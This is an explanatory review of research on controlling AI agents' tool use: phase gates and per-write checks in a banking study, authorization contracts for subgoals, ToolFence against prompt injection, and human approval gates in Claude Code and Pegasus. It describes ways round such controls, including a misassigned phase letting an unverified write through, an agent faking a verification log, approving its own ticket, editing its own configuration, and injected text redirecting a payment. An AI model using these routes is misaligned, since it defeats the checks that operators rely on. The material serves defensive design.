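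Some of these are not ordinary writes. One of the eight is a general caller that runs whatever the agent has unlocked, including a lookup that only lists a customer's accounts. Running that lookup without having verified the customer still breaks the bank's rule. Transferring the customer to a human colleague also counts, although it is probably harmless.

The measure also depends entirely on the log entry. It counts an account change as unauthorized if the agent checked two details but forgot to log the result, but not if the agent logged a check it never made. *Veritas* (2026), which describes a way to generate automatic graders for agent tasks, gives the same priority to the database record that the log leaves, and a mention of a date of birth in the conversation cannot replace that record.

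### Three agents

The study compares three agents that use the same models and tools. The baseline agent has only the bank's general instructions. The skill-file agent also reads three documents, which cover banking procedures, conversation structure and how to search the bank's rules, but it can call any tool at any time. The third agent runs inside the state machine.

| Phase | What the agent does | What comes next |
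|---|---|---|
| Greeting | Opens the conversation | Triage |
| Triage | Finds out what the customer wants | Verification, once the agent has found the customer's record; an advisory phase, if the customer only wants information |
| Verification | Checks and logs the customer's identity | Planning |
| Planning | Lists the customer's requests | Execution |
| Execution | Carries them out | Confirmation, when the list is empty |
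| Confirmation | Confirms the outcome | Complete |

The machine can also enter an "escalate" phase after too many failed calls. On every turn, code updates a few facts about the conversation, such as whether verification has succeeded. It then determines the phase and gives the model that phase's instructions and tools.

Lim and colleagues ran the agents on Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Qwen3.5-Flash, DeepSeek-v4-Flash and DeepSeek-v4-Pro. In one condition, they supplied the documents each task required. In the other, the agent had to search for them, which sharply reduced success on every model. Each agent attempted each task once per model and condition.

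### How a write gets past the phase gate

To prevent unverified writes, the state machine returns to verification if the phase is execution and the customer is unverified. This rule works only if the code has assigned the right phase. If the code assigns the wrong phase to a caller who claims to be Yuki, the rule may not prevent an unverified write.

1. The caller gives Yuki's name, asks why the card has an annual fee, and adds that she would like the bank to waive it.
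2. In triage, the state machine treats this as a request for information and enters the advisory phase.
3. The advisory phase skips verification, because anyone may ask about fees. The `verified` flag remains false.
4. The model finds the fee-waiver tool in the bank's documents and calls it.
5. The identity rule does not run, because the phase is not execution. If the advisory phase includes the general caller, the bank waives the fee for someone who has given only a name.

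A failed search may open another route. After too many failed searches, the machine moves to the advisory phase. It applies this retry rule before any other, including the identity rule.

In the notation used for the newsletter, an unverified write is possible whenever the agent can reach some phase φ whose set *A*(φ) contains a write while `verified` is false. A precondition check removes the dependence on φ. It lets a write *w* through only if

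*w* ∈ *A* and `verified` = true

so a wrongly assigned phase makes no difference. Lim and colleagues describe their phase gate as one that routes the agent without blocking the call. It changes what the model is likely to try next, but the tool still carries out whatever request reaches it.

### The check on each write

Lim and colleagues then enforced the identity rule in the tools, which rejected every write until verification had succeeded. They tried this on DeepSeek-v4-Pro with the documents supplied.

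| | Baseline | Phase gate | Check on each write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with an unauthorized write | 4.3% | 4.4% | None |
| Unauthorized writes | 6 of 441 | 7 of 383 | 0 of 467 |
| Task success | 0.462 | 0.200 | 0.490 |

The first two percentages each represent four tasks, out of 93 for the baseline and 90 for the phase gate. The phase gate did not eliminate unauthorized writes, but there are too few cases to tell whether it made them slightly more or less common.

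The check refuses exactly the calls that the measure counts, so the result has to be zero if the code works. The more useful finding is that the agent still made 467 writes and succeeded about as often as before, because an agent that never acted would also have a perfect compliance record. Three small open models in the study came close to this, making about one write every two or three tasks. In one task, Gemma-4 made 27 tool calls, all looking up the same customer's name.

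The success rate rose from 0.462 to 0.490, or about three more tasks in a hundred. With one run per task, that difference could easily be due to chance.

The phase gate's lower success rate is not due to chance. Across all models and conditions, there were 178 comparisons in which either the baseline or the state machine succeeded and the other failed, and the baseline succeeded in 132 of them. The state machine also cost more. In the June version, with the documents supplied, each task on DeepSeek-v4-Pro cost 1.16 cents for the baseline and 1.82 cents for the state machine. Dividing by the success rates gives about 2.5 and 9.1 cents per solved task. When the agents had to search for documents, the November figures were 2.2 and 7.2 cents per task.

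### Why the state machine failed so many tasks

Besides controlling when the agent could write, the state machine gave the model a smaller set of tools in each phase, made it list its tasks, sorted them by keywords, limited retries and required either text or a tool call in some phases. Any of these other features could have reduced task success.

The task list seems a likely cause. During execution, the code crosses off the first item after each successful tool call and moves to confirmation when the list is empty. Yuki makes one request, but the agent needs many calls to handle it. If the code crossed off "close the card" after the first lookup, the machine would leave execution with most of the work undone.

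The state machine also made more mistakes in the writes it attempted. In the June version, with the documents supplied, 53 per cent of its writes on DeepSeek-v4-Pro had the correct arguments, compared with 72 per cent for the baseline.

Lim and colleagues give a more general reason for expecting lower success. Let Π be all the ways an agent could behave and Π_G the smaller set that a gate allows. Then

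max over Π_G of E[success] ≤ max over Π of E[success]

because removing options cannot improve the best one. But a precondition check removes options too, and success did not fall when they added it. The inequality describes the best possible agent, whereas a real agent may do better if a gate removes a mistake it would otherwise have made. It therefore doesn't explain why one gate was so much more costly than the other.

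### Results that complicate the comparison

The phase gate reduced unauthorized writes on some models. It helped most on Haiku 4.5, which, without a gate, often wrote before verifying.

| Model and condition | Baseline | Skill files | Phase gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5, documents supplied | 41.7% | 15.6% | 11.7% |
| Haiku 4.5, agent searches | 12.5% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Flash, agent searches | 14.6% | 3.1% | 13.5% |
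| DeepSeek-v4-Flash, agent searches | 2.1% | 2.1% | 9.5% |

Each figure is the share of tasks with at least one unauthorized write. With the documents supplied, both scaffolds removed most of Haiku's violations, but neither would satisfy a bank that needed a guarantee. The phase gate allowed unauthorized writes in fewer tasks than the skill files did, but tended to allow more of them in those tasks. Of all individual writes, 27.6 per cent were unauthorized with the phase gate, compared with 12.5 per cent with the skill files.

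The improvement on Haiku came with lower task success. The skill files lowered success by 9.4 percentage points when the documents were supplied, but the drop was not significant when the agent had to search. In the June version, in which Haiku also played the customer, the state machine lowered success from 12.6 to 5.6 per cent with the documents supplied.

On DeepSeek-v4-Flash, by contrast, the phase gate introduced unauthorized writes in six tasks where the baseline had made none, and it prevented none. Six tasks is a small number, and the study made many comparisons, but the result should discourage adding a state machine to a model that already follows the rule.

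The rate of unauthorized writes also depends on which model plays the customer. With GPT-4o mini as the customer, Qwen's baseline agent made unauthorized writes in 32.0 per cent of tasks when the documents were supplied, and skill files appeared to cut this to 11.3 per cent. With DeepSeek-v4-Pro as the customer, the baseline rate was only 10.4 per cent and the benefit disappeared. Lim and colleagues think GPT-4o mini, the weaker simulator, handled the identity questions badly, so more conversations reached a write without a successful verification. The November comparisons therefore use the same simulated customer throughout, and their percentages are not estimates of what would happen with real customers.

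### Repeated failed calls

The study also counted tasks in which an agent made at least four failed calls in a row to the same tool. The state machine had the highest rate in nine of the ten combinations of model and condition. On DeepSeek-v4-Pro with the documents supplied, its rate was 6.7 per cent, compared with 1.1 per cent for the baseline. The highest rate was 10.4 per cent, on Qwen.

This is surprising because the state machine limited retries. It allowed three for `log_verification` and two for the general caller before escalating. But the limits covered only four tools, and another rule may have made failures more likely. If a phase required a tool call and the model wrote text instead, the code prompted the model again and forced it to call a tool. A model that needed to ask the customer for a missing account number might then have had to guess it.

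A drug laboratory that keeps retesting a bad batch may eventually get a false pass. Most of these failures may have been less serious, since repeatedly calling a tool with the wrong account number mainly wastes money. Repeated attempts to log a verification would be more worrying, but the published rate doesn't separate them from the rest.

### Does the guarantee belong on the action?

Other experiments support checking each write. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) used a related airline benchmark whose tools carry out any well-formed request, even one the airline's policy forbids. They added four checks, including one that refuses to cancel a booking unless its fare, timing and insurance allow it. Across 50 tasks, each run five times, GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent. The gain was almost the same when they repeated the experiment with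 15 new runs per task.

Nearly all of that improvement came from the cancellation check, which was right in all 161 of its refusals. Another of the four checks was right only 5 per cent of the time. The checks also let a call through if their code crashed, which would be a poor choice for a bank's identity rule.

A badly written check can also stop an agent from working. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) used a language model to turn written policies into checks. The model converted "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two lookups the agent needed to authenticate anyone. They therefore test each rule for such faults before using it. Their checks reduced the share of airline writes that broke a rule from 66.3 to 2.6 per cent. The number of writes also fell, from 353 to 116, yet task success improved or held steady.

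Yu and colleagues' checks accept facts only from tool results and the customer's messages, never from the agent's own claims. The bank experiment's identity check is weaker. It relies on a successful `log_verification` call, which is a tool result, but the agent decides when to make that call and whether the customer's answers match. An agent whose write fails because the customer is unverified could log a verification without asking any questions and try again. The write would then succeed and count as authorized in the study.

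Nobody has measured how often an agent would invent a verification. DeepSeek-v4-Pro already verified customers in nearly every task, so it had little reason to do so. Haiku would have been a much harder test. A bank could avoid the problem by having a separate program compare the customer's answers with the bank's records and write the log entry. The check should also confirm that the verified customer owns the account the agent wants to change, since one `verified` flag for the whole conversation doesn't establish that.

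Lim and colleagues' experiment changed both what information the rule uses and whether the tool blocks a forbidden call, so their conclusion doesn't separate the two choices.

| What the rule reads | Code chooses the agent's phase and tools | The tool refuses the call |
|---|---|---|
| A phase that code infers from the conversation | Tested | Not tested |
| The record of the customer's verification | Tested as part of the state machine | Tested |
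| A phase that an outside party sets | Not tested | Not tested |

The results are good evidence for having the tool refuse the call. They are much weaker evidence about phases, because the phase gate could not refuse calls. A tool could also enforce phases by refusing every write unless the bank's own record showed that the case was in the execution phase.

### Phases that somebody else records

A medicine batch leaves quarantine when a Qualified Person certifies it. No program infers from the laboratory's correspondence that the batch is probably ready. The bank's state machine had to make that kind of inference after every message, and a wrong inference could change what the agent was able to do.

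Some coding systems record the agent's current phase. *StateM* (2026) describes one that shows the agent its phase, so the agent doesn't have to infer it from a long transcript. The agent must pass checks to leave a phase, but it can use tools and edit files freely within it. A phase gate therefore doesn't need to remove as many tools as the bank's state machine did.

A recorded phase is still unreliable if the agent supplies the evidence for it. In the first implementations of *IACDM* (2026), a method for AI-assisted software development, the agent marked each exit condition as met, and the state machine only checked the marks. In the later design, a separate process watches the tests run and records whether they passed. The agent has no tool for changing that entry, but it could edit the record directly if it had access to the files. The program also has to reload the record before each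 tool call, because a gate that reads an old copy may apply the wrong phase.

*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* adds an audit log that cryptographically links each entry to the one before, which makes tampering easier to detect. Its developers tested the phase rules by trying to break them. Lim and colleagues' gate would have benefited from a similar test that set `verified` to false and tried every write tool in every phase.

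Reddy and colleagues describe a retail tool that cancels an order only if the shop's database lists it as "pending", a simple example of a tool enforcing a recorded phase. If an agent misunderstands the conversation and tries to cancel an order at any other stage, the tool returns an error and changes nothing. Extra checks added little in that setting because the tools already enforced their own conditions. The evidence is indirect because the experiment was not designed to compare phases with preconditions, but it does show that a status can be as firm as any other condition when the tool enforces it.

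### A fair test of an externally set phase

A fair comparison would need a party other than the agent to set the phase. At the bank, this could be an identity service that sends a code to the customer's registered phone and moves the case to the execution phase when the customer enters it correctly. The agent could request this check but could not record its result. Each case would need its own phase, so that verifying one customer did not give the agent access to another's account.

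The researchers would then run at least four versions of the same agent:

- one with no gate;
- one whose tools check the identity record before each write;
- one whose tools check the recorded phase before each write;
- one that also hides the tools that the phase forbids.

All four versions should use the same instructions, without the task list, retry limits or forced tool calls. Comparing the two phase versions would show whether hiding tools lowers success. Comparing the recorded phase with the identity check would show whether the phase adds anything. For a single rule, the two may behave almost identically.

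The tasks would have to include cases in which phase gating and per-action checks should give different results. One task could give the agent a new write tool that nobody has attached a check to. A phase with a fixed list of tools would block it. In another task, a customer could make two requests that have reached different stages. Some callers should be impostors who give the wrong date of birth, so that the researchers can count false verifications as well as missing ones. The researchers should also count legitimate calls that the gate refuses.

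Each version would need roughly 370 independent runs to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in unauthorized writes from 4.3 to 1 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold. That is about four runs of each of the 97 tasks, and in practice more, because repeated runs of the same task tend to go wrong in the same way. Testing Haiku would take fewer runs because it breaks the rule much more often, and would also show what an agent does when a gate frequently refuses its calls.

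## Permission that depends on what an agent has already done

The bank's identity check depends only on whether the agent has logged a verification. Other rules depend on how several earlier actions combine. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives a small example in which an agent has to diagnose a failed deployment (the release of a new version of a program). The agent may change which build of the program is selected and where users' traffic goes. But if it selects an unreviewed build and then sends production traffic to it, it has published unreviewed code, which the task forbids.

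### Two histories that end with the same action

| Step | Safe history | Unsafe history |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Select the unreviewed build | Select the unreviewed build |
| 2 | Record a review | Send production traffic to the build |
| 3 | Send production traffic to the build | |

All three actions are on the agent's list of permitted actions. When the agent asks to send production traffic, a program that checks only the list receives the same request whether or not the build was reviewed, so it must give the same answer. Allowing the request would let unreviewed code through, while refusing it would mean the agent could never publish a reviewed build either. Changing the list doesn't help, because the two cases differ in what happened earlier. Inspecting the system afterwards would reveal the violation, but by then users would be running the unreviewed code.

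A precondition check could require a recorded review before any change to the traffic. But the agent could send production traffic to the selected build while that build was an old, reviewed one, and then select a new, unreviewed build. Selecting the build would complete the forbidden combination, and that action has no check. Someone would have to find every action that could complete the combination and add a check to each. Zhu and Wang instead describe the combination once, as a state that must never occur, and test every action against it.

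A phase gate with a review phase would also work if the agent followed the phases. In the example, however, the agent rewrites its plan after the first step. It leaves out the review and replaces its goal with one that counts as complete when "production responds". Zhu and Wang therefore require authorization for changes of plan as well as for tool calls.

### Checking a subgoal before it starts

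The method begins with a fixed vocabulary that lists the effects the agent can have, such as selecting a build, and the facts that describe the system, such as whether production traffic reaches that build. The person who assigns the task then approves a contract that uses this vocabulary to set out the permitted sequences of effects, the forbidden states, the condition for success, the resources the agent may use and any outstanding obligations, such as the review. A language model may draft the contract, but it takes effect only after a person or a trusted policy service approves it. The agent's explanations in ordinary language never count as permission.

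When the agent wants to add or replace a subgoal, or delegate one to another agent, it must declare every sequence of effects that the subgoal could produce. Let *K*(new) be that set, *K*(parent) the sequences still open to the goal above it, *L* the sequences the contract permits, and *t* what the agent has done so far. The checker accepts the subgoal only if

*K*(new) ⊆ *K*(parent) ∩ *t*⁻¹*L*

where *t*⁻¹*L* means everything that may still follow *t*. If the contract permits only "select, review, route", then after the selection the agent may still do "review, route", or stop partway. The unsafe subgoal begins with "route", so the checker refuses it before the agent has changed the traffic.

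Every goal above the new one, up to the main task, imposes the same limit, so an agent cannot recover a lost permission by creating a subgoal of a subgoal. A subgoal also cannot add resources or drop an obligation, and completing it must help satisfy its parent's success condition. This last rule would rule out "production responds" even if all the effects were harmless, because a site can respond while the fault remains undiagnosed.

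The checker returns one of four answers. "Allow" lets the subgoal start, and "deny" means the subgoal breaks a rule. "Indeterminate" means the checker lacks information or has reached a size limit, and "reauthorize" means the policy or the state of the system has changed since the last approval. When the agent acts, the system checks again, reserves one exact effect and carries out only that. If a colleague withdraws the review in the meantime, the reservation lapses.

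Parallel work needs another rule, because one branch of the plan could select the build while another redirected the traffic. By default only one branch can act at a time, and any change to the plan invalidates the other branches' permissions. To run branches together, the agent must request an explicit join that names them and any required order. The checker then tests every way of interleaving their steps. For branches with ℓ₁, ℓ₂, … steps, there can be as many as

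(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + …)! / (ℓ₁! × ℓ₂! × …)

interleavings. Two branches of five steps each have 252, and two branches of six have 924. The prototype stores at most 256 sequences for a goal, so it could join the five-step branches but not the six-step ones, unless a required order ruled out most of the combinations.

The agent cannot change the main task. If the user also wants the agent to rewrite the faulty program, the user must approve a new contract, which starts a new "epoch" with fresh permissions.

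### What the evaluation measured

Zhu and Wang wrote 48 pairs of cases, each with a harmless version and a "drifted" one in which the agent's plan or actions exceeded the task. They took the outlines of half the pairs from public benchmarks. They ran all 96 cases through their method and five simpler controls. Every control completed all 48 harmless cases, so the differences are in the drifted cases.

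| Control | Drifted cases completed without detection | Drifted cases that reached a forbidden state |
|---|---|---|
| List of permitted actions | 44 | 33 |
| List of actions and resources for each goal | 39 | 33 |
| Declared purpose of each step | 39 | 33 |
| Inspection of the final state | 11 | 33, all detected afterwards |
| Full history and planned sequence | 11 | 0 |
| Zhu and Wang's method | 0 | 0 |

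A control that took the history and the planned sequence into account prevented all 33 forbidden states. It missed 11 other cases, which involved wider resources, outdated approvals and one incomplete join. The control had no information about any of these, so the full method was bound to do better on them.

The experiment didn't use a language model. Zhu and Wang wrote the contracts, the agent's proposals and the correct answers, and the 48 pairs share 25 distinct structures. The zeros therefore show that the code does what its designers intended, as the zero in the bank experiment did, but they don't measure how often a real agent would drift. The perfect score on harmless cases is even weaker evidence of performance in real use, because an agent working on an unfamiliar fault will propose sensible plans that the contract's author didn't expect.

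The checks take little computing time. On an Apple M4 Max, the median check took 0.08 milliseconds for a subgoal and 0.02 for an effect, and carrying out the effect added 0.04. A check on a larger plan, with 256 possible sequences, took about 140 times as long as in the reference case, but even the slowest type of accepted request took less than 27 milliseconds in 99 per cent of trials. Zhu and Wang did not measure how long it takes a person to write a contract, which would probably take the most time.

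### Older rules that remember

Thomas and Sandhu complained in 1997 that ordinary access control kept no memory of past accesses. In their scheme, an organization could suspend an authorization and later reinstate it, and could write rules that linked one authorization to another. Two of these links show how easily a rule about history can leave a gap:

- review < route: if both happen, the review must come first;
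- route → review: if the agent changes the traffic, a review must happen too.

The deployment needs both the ordering rule and the rule that requires a review. The unsafe history passes the ordering rule because it contains no review to put in order, and if the deployment only required a review, someone could do it a week after publication.

Thomas and Sandhu expected an organization to write such links for workflows it already understood, as a film production does when it sets its rules for dailies. Zhu and Wang also let an untrusted agent propose new steps during the work.

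Separation of duty is another rule that depends on past actions. It divides a sensitive transaction among several people so that no one person can both commit and conceal a fraud. David Clark and David Wilson made it central to their 1987 account of computer security in business. In a purchasing department, for example, the clerk who orders the goods should not also confirm their arrival and approve the payment. A company can permanently assign these jobs to different people, or it can let any qualified clerk do any of them, as long as nobody does two for the same order. The flexible version requires a record of who did what. Thomas and Sandhu proposed keeping this record for each authorization.

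The deployment example needs a separation rule because the agent is itself allowed to "record a review". Zhu and Wang require evidence from a trusted catalogue before an obligation counts as met, but whoever writes the contract still has to decide what evidence is good enough. A separation rule would exclude a review by the agent that selected the build or by any agent it started. A second copy of the same model would satisfy a rule that only required two agents, but it would give less protection than a second person because both copies may overlook the same fault.

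### Why a monitor can prevent harm but cannot ensure success

Schneider showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that a program that watches another program run, and stops it just before a violation, can enforce only "safety properties". These are rules whose violation happens at a definite point and cannot be put right by anything that follows. Basin et al. (2012) note that rules about past accesses are safety properties.

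One of his examples forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The monitor has two states, "no file read" and "file read". When the program opens a file, the monitor moves to the second state and blocks any later attempt to send. It needs to store only one fact, however long the program runs. For the deployment, the monitor would have to track which build the agent had selected, whether that build had been reviewed and where the traffic was going.

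Another example is a customer who has paid for a service. A monitor can block the seller from doing anything else until the seller provides the service, but it cannot make the seller provide it, because the seller can simply stop. However long the customer has waited, the service could still come next, so the history is never definitely bad. Similarly, a monitor can keep an agent from publishing unreviewed code but cannot make it find the fault, because an agent that does nothing breaks none of these rules.

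A deadline makes it clear when the agent has broken the rule, but a monitor cannot keep the deadline from passing. If the agent must repair the site within an hour, the monitor can only observe the failure when the hour is over. It can enforce a limit of 100 steps by refusing the 101st, although the site may still be down. A more powerful monitor could restore the previous build itself, but somebody would have to specify that repair in advance.

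Zhu and Wang's guarantees have the same limits. They prove that no permitted effect causes a forbidden state if the vocabulary, checker and software that carries out the effects are all sound. They also prove that if the agent closes the main task, the conditions required for success hold. The second guarantee would stop an agent from declaring the deployment repaired because it had reached an easier subgoal. But the agent could still make one unacceptable proposal after another and never finish, so an urgent task still needs a person who can take over.

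### Fixed rules compared with a model's judgment

Contracts take work to write, and a language model could instead judge whether each action fits the user's request. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) tested this approach, fixed rules, and a combination of the two. The paper addresses prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email or web page. In its example, a user asks an agent to pay $100 to a company called BillPay, and the hidden text directs the payment to someone called Mallory. A list of permitted tools cannot prevent this, because the agent uses the same payment tool to send the same amount.

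In ToolFence, a model turns the user's request into narrow permissions before the agent reads any outside material. A permission to pay a bill, for example, specifies the payment tool, the recipient, the amount and a single use. Ordinary code then checks every tool call against these permissions and the stage the work has reached. If no permission covers a call, a separate model decides whether to grant one. After the payment goes through, its permission is used up, so a second identical payment fails.

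Li and colleagues removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. They tested this with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, on tasks with malicious instructions in tool results and stored memories.

| Version | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Model judgments per task | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 45.4% | 40.1% | 0 | 1.0× |
| Model judges every call | 7.0% | 42.0% | 2.8 | 3.6× |
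| Fixed permissions only | 4.8% | 35.8% | 0 | 1.5× |
| ToolFence | 5.1% | 44.3% | 0.9 | 1.8× |

The model that judged every call missed slightly more attacks than the fixed permissions did. However, the agent left more work unfinished under the fixed permissions, and completed fewer tasks than it did with no defence. A model had written those permissions from the request alone, so a person who knew the task well might have omitted fewer. With the two defences combined, the agent completed the most tasks and kept nearly all of the protection.

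In a separate test, Li and colleagues used 285 unauthorized proposals and 227 legitimate ones to measure how much the history-based limits add. Checking only the tool let through 89 per cent of the unauthorized proposals, and checking where the arguments came from reduced this to 81 per cent. Adding the stage of the work cut it to 41 per cent, and a limit on the number of uses cut it to 2 per cent, without refusing any legitimate proposal. These last two improvements are large partly because the researchers deliberately included proposals made at the wrong stage and attempts to reuse exhausted permissions. The five remaining failures all came from one task, in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account as a new landlord's.

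ToolFence did much worse against attacks that developed over many steps, 20 to 38 per cent of which succeeded, depending on the agent's model. The attackers spread their instructions over several records until the harmful action looked like a necessary part of the job, and the reviewing model could then grant too broad a permission. ToolFence also uses this review to set permissions for subgoals the agent invents, so the model's judgment is least reliable where fixed rules most need supplementing.

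*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) reports a test of rules that involve no model. Uchibeke's company, which develops the system, ran a public contest in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorized transfers. Under a permissive policy, 74.6 per cent of attempts succeeded, and the agent's model declined to request a transfer in only about a quarter of all attempts. Under the strictest policy, none of 879 attempts succeeded.

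But Uchibeke describes the strictest policy as having "zero capabilities, $0 limit", so it would block every transfer, including one the account holder wanted. The result is good evidence that persuading the model did not get anyone past the code, but the paper does not report how often a policy loose enough for ordinary banking would refuse a valid payment.

The system took a median of 53 milliseconds to make a decision on the company's servers. It evaluated each call without considering earlier ones. Uchibeke acknowledges that a series of small permitted transfers could therefore exceed an intended total, and planned to add running totals in the next version. Surapani and colleagues list limits on such combined effects among the main unsolved problems in authorizing agents.

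### Effects that nobody described

A manufacturer can write the rules for a batch of tablets before production starts, but an agent investigating a fault may need a step that nobody planned. Zhu and Wang therefore restrict the effects of the agent's actions and let it choose its own steps. If the agent invents a way to diagnose the fault that involves only reading logs and running tests on a copy, the contract need not mention it.

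The contract's author still has to predict which effects the work will require. ToolFence's results give a rough idea of how often an initial set of permissions falls short. The completion rate fell from 44.3 to 35.8 per cent when the system could not grant permissions during the work, so about a fifth of the tasks that the full system completed seem to have depended on a permission it lacked at the start.

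The rule can fail if the contract's author overlooks an effect, whereas a missing permission only delays the work. Schneider pointed out that his ban on sending messages works only if someone has identified every way to send one, including those "buried deep within the bowels of the target". In the deployment example, the agent might edit a configuration file that the production server reads when it next restarts, without changing the selected build or the traffic. If the contract's author had classed that edit as harmless, unreviewed code could reach users without the system recording a forbidden state. Zhu and Wang's proof would still be correct, because it covers only the effects and states in the vocabulary.

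Their system refuses an effect it doesn't recognize, so the greater danger is a broad tool whose effects are hard to classify. On a command line, for example, "run repair.sh" may be harmless or replace the live program, depending on what the agent has written in that file. A contract would be more useful if the company gave the agent narrow tools, such as one that sets the production build to a stated version, and kept the general command line on a test machine.

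Contracts are most practical for recurring tasks in which only a few effects matter, such as deployments, refunds and mailings. It makes sense to write the forbidden states first, because a rule such as "No unreviewed build receives production traffic" applies to every deployment, while a list of permitted sequences may need rewriting for each one. Zhu and Wang's prototype needs such a list, with at most 64 effects in each sequence, so it cannot fully describe a task in which the agent may restart a test server any number of times. Their theory allows broader approximations, which they have not implemented and which would give more "indeterminate" answers.

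An agent that revises its proposal after each refusal may eventually find an effect that the author misclassified and get a false pass, just as a laboratory may if it keeps retesting. After several refusals for the same goal, the system should suspend the agent until someone has looked at the proposals and the contract.

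## People approving agents' actions before release

Someone who approves the goal "pay the outstanding invoices" has not seen the recipients or the amounts. UT Austin's rule that each approval must cover one exact effect comes with a sequence for applying it:

1. The agent prepares the action without carrying it out. Its proposal states the target, the new values, the timing and the conditions that must hold.
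2. A person approves that proposal. The approval records who gave it, expires after 15 minutes and works only once. It also contains a digest of the proposal, a short value that changes if anyone alters the contents.
3. Immediately before acting, the system checks the proposal, the approval and the conditions again.
4. The system acts and keeps a receipt of who approved the action, what it rechecked and what changed.

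### A supplier blocked after approval

*Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) uses the example of an agent that proposes to change invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid". Suppose a finance manager approves the change at 14:04. At 14:07 a colleague blocks the supplier after a fraud warning, and at 14:10 the system is ready to act.

| What the system checks at 14:10 | At approval | Now | Result |
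|---|---|---|---|
| The request | Invoice 4711, pending to paid | The same | Pass |
| The approval | Valid until 14:19, unused | Still valid and unused | Pass |
| The invoice | Pending | Pending | Pass |
| The supplier | Active | Blocked | Fail |

A system that compared only the request with the approval would pay, because neither has changed. The supplier check stops the payment, so the agent has to prepare a new proposal. The digest check in the first row would fail if the agent had instead replaced 4711 with 4712 after the manager approved.

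The check works only if it includes the supplier's status. Zhang and colleagues tie each approval to a numbered version of the task's state, so that any relevant change cancels it. But if the company counts too many facts as relevant, correcting a phone number could mean the manager has to approve the invoice again.

Someone could also block the supplier between the check and the payment. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) therefore calls for the system to recheck authority and use up the approval in one indivisible step, immediately before the action takes effect.

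The receipt matters because an approved call may have effects nobody approved. In another version of the invoice example, a database rule adds a notification whenever an invoice changes. The database reports success, although nobody approved the notification. Zhang and colleagues' system keeps both changes provisional, compares them with the approved result and cancels both. In tests on 12 business tasks, it accepted every run without a fault and rejected the result in all 39 combinations of task and deliberate fault.

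A company can't hold back a payment it has already sent to a bank. If the bank's reply gets lost, the receipt should record the outcome as unknown, because trying again might pay the supplier twice. Zhang and colleagues' system marks the approval as used before it sends anything, so the approval can't be reused for a second payment after a crash.

### What the approver sees

The approver also needs an accurate description of the action. If the agent writes the description, it can show one payment and make another. Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, put the display in a gateway that the agent cannot reach. The approver's phone signs a digest of the call, and the gateway carries out only the call it has stored. In 27,108 scripted trials, this design stopped agents from substituting another action, reusing an old approval or exceeding an approval's terms. Approvals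 that were not tied to a specific call allowed all three every time.

An accurate description of an action can still omit the reason to refuse it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so the approver needs to know the file's history, much as the deployment checker needed to know whether anyone had reviewed the build.

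Hossain and colleagues tested four displays on 80 volunteers, who each judged 12 requests. Half the requests were unsafe.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
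| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

More information clearly helped, though the difference in unsafe approvals between the last two displays could be due to chance. Even with the best display, the volunteers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. Real reviewers may do worse because they see such requests far less often.

### A release gate in Claude Code

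Claude Code lets a company attach a hook, a script that runs before the agent acts and can allow the action, block it or require a person's approval. Anthropic gives the example of an insurer that releases its customer website to three environments. The hook lets the agent release freely to the development environment. It requires approval from the person running the session before a release to staging, where the company rehearses releases.

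An agent can release to production only if the release manager has approved a change ticket for that exact version. The agent must supply the ticket number, which the hook looks up in the company's change system. If the hook finds no such approval, it blocks the call and tells the agent how to request one. It also blocks the release if the script fails to start or takes too long. The hook requires a recorded approval rather than the agent's claim that someone agreed, just as a medicine batch needs a Qualified Person's certificate before release.

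The example script checks the ticket's status and version, but not its age or whether anyone has already used it. Suppose the release manager approves a version on Monday and the company withdraws it on Tuesday because customers can't log in. Unless someone closes the ticket, the agent could release that version again on Wednesday. The company could prevent this by having the change system close each ticket after one release.

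The gate also depends on who can change the records and settings behind it. An agent with write access to the change system could approve its own ticket. An engineer can switch off a hook stored in the project's settings. Anthropic recommends putting essential hooks in managed settings, which an engineer's own settings cannot override, and keeping their scripts in a folder that only administrators can edit.

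Engineers still have some ways around a managed hook. The script runs in the engineer's session, so someone who changes that session's environment can change the script's result. The script also identifies each deployment environment by the server's name, and a server labelled "deploy-dev" might release to production. Anthropic advises having the production server check the ticket as well. That check is harder to avoid because it doesn't depend on the engineer's computer.

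### Submitting scientific workflows

PegasusAI Studio is a web-based system in which scientists use agents to build and run large computations on shared computers. A workflow in this setting is a set of linked computing jobs, sometimes hundreds of them. Thareja, Rynge and colleagues (2026), in *Pegasus AI Studio*, describe three levels of independence:

- at "assist", the agent proposes changes and the user makes them;
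- at "approve", the agent works by itself but needs confirmation for riskier actions;
- at "autopilot", it needs no confirmation.

The default is "approve". The agent can read logs and edit files in the user's workflow and data folders without asking, but it must ask before submitting any workflow, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands. It must also ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home folder, because those files include its own configuration, which it could edit to remove the need for approval.

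In one case, a workflow that reconstructs images of the black hole M87 failed twice. The agent found that three software packages were missing, rebuilt them with the user's approval and resubmitted the workflow. All 55 jobs then succeeded, less than an hour after the first failure.

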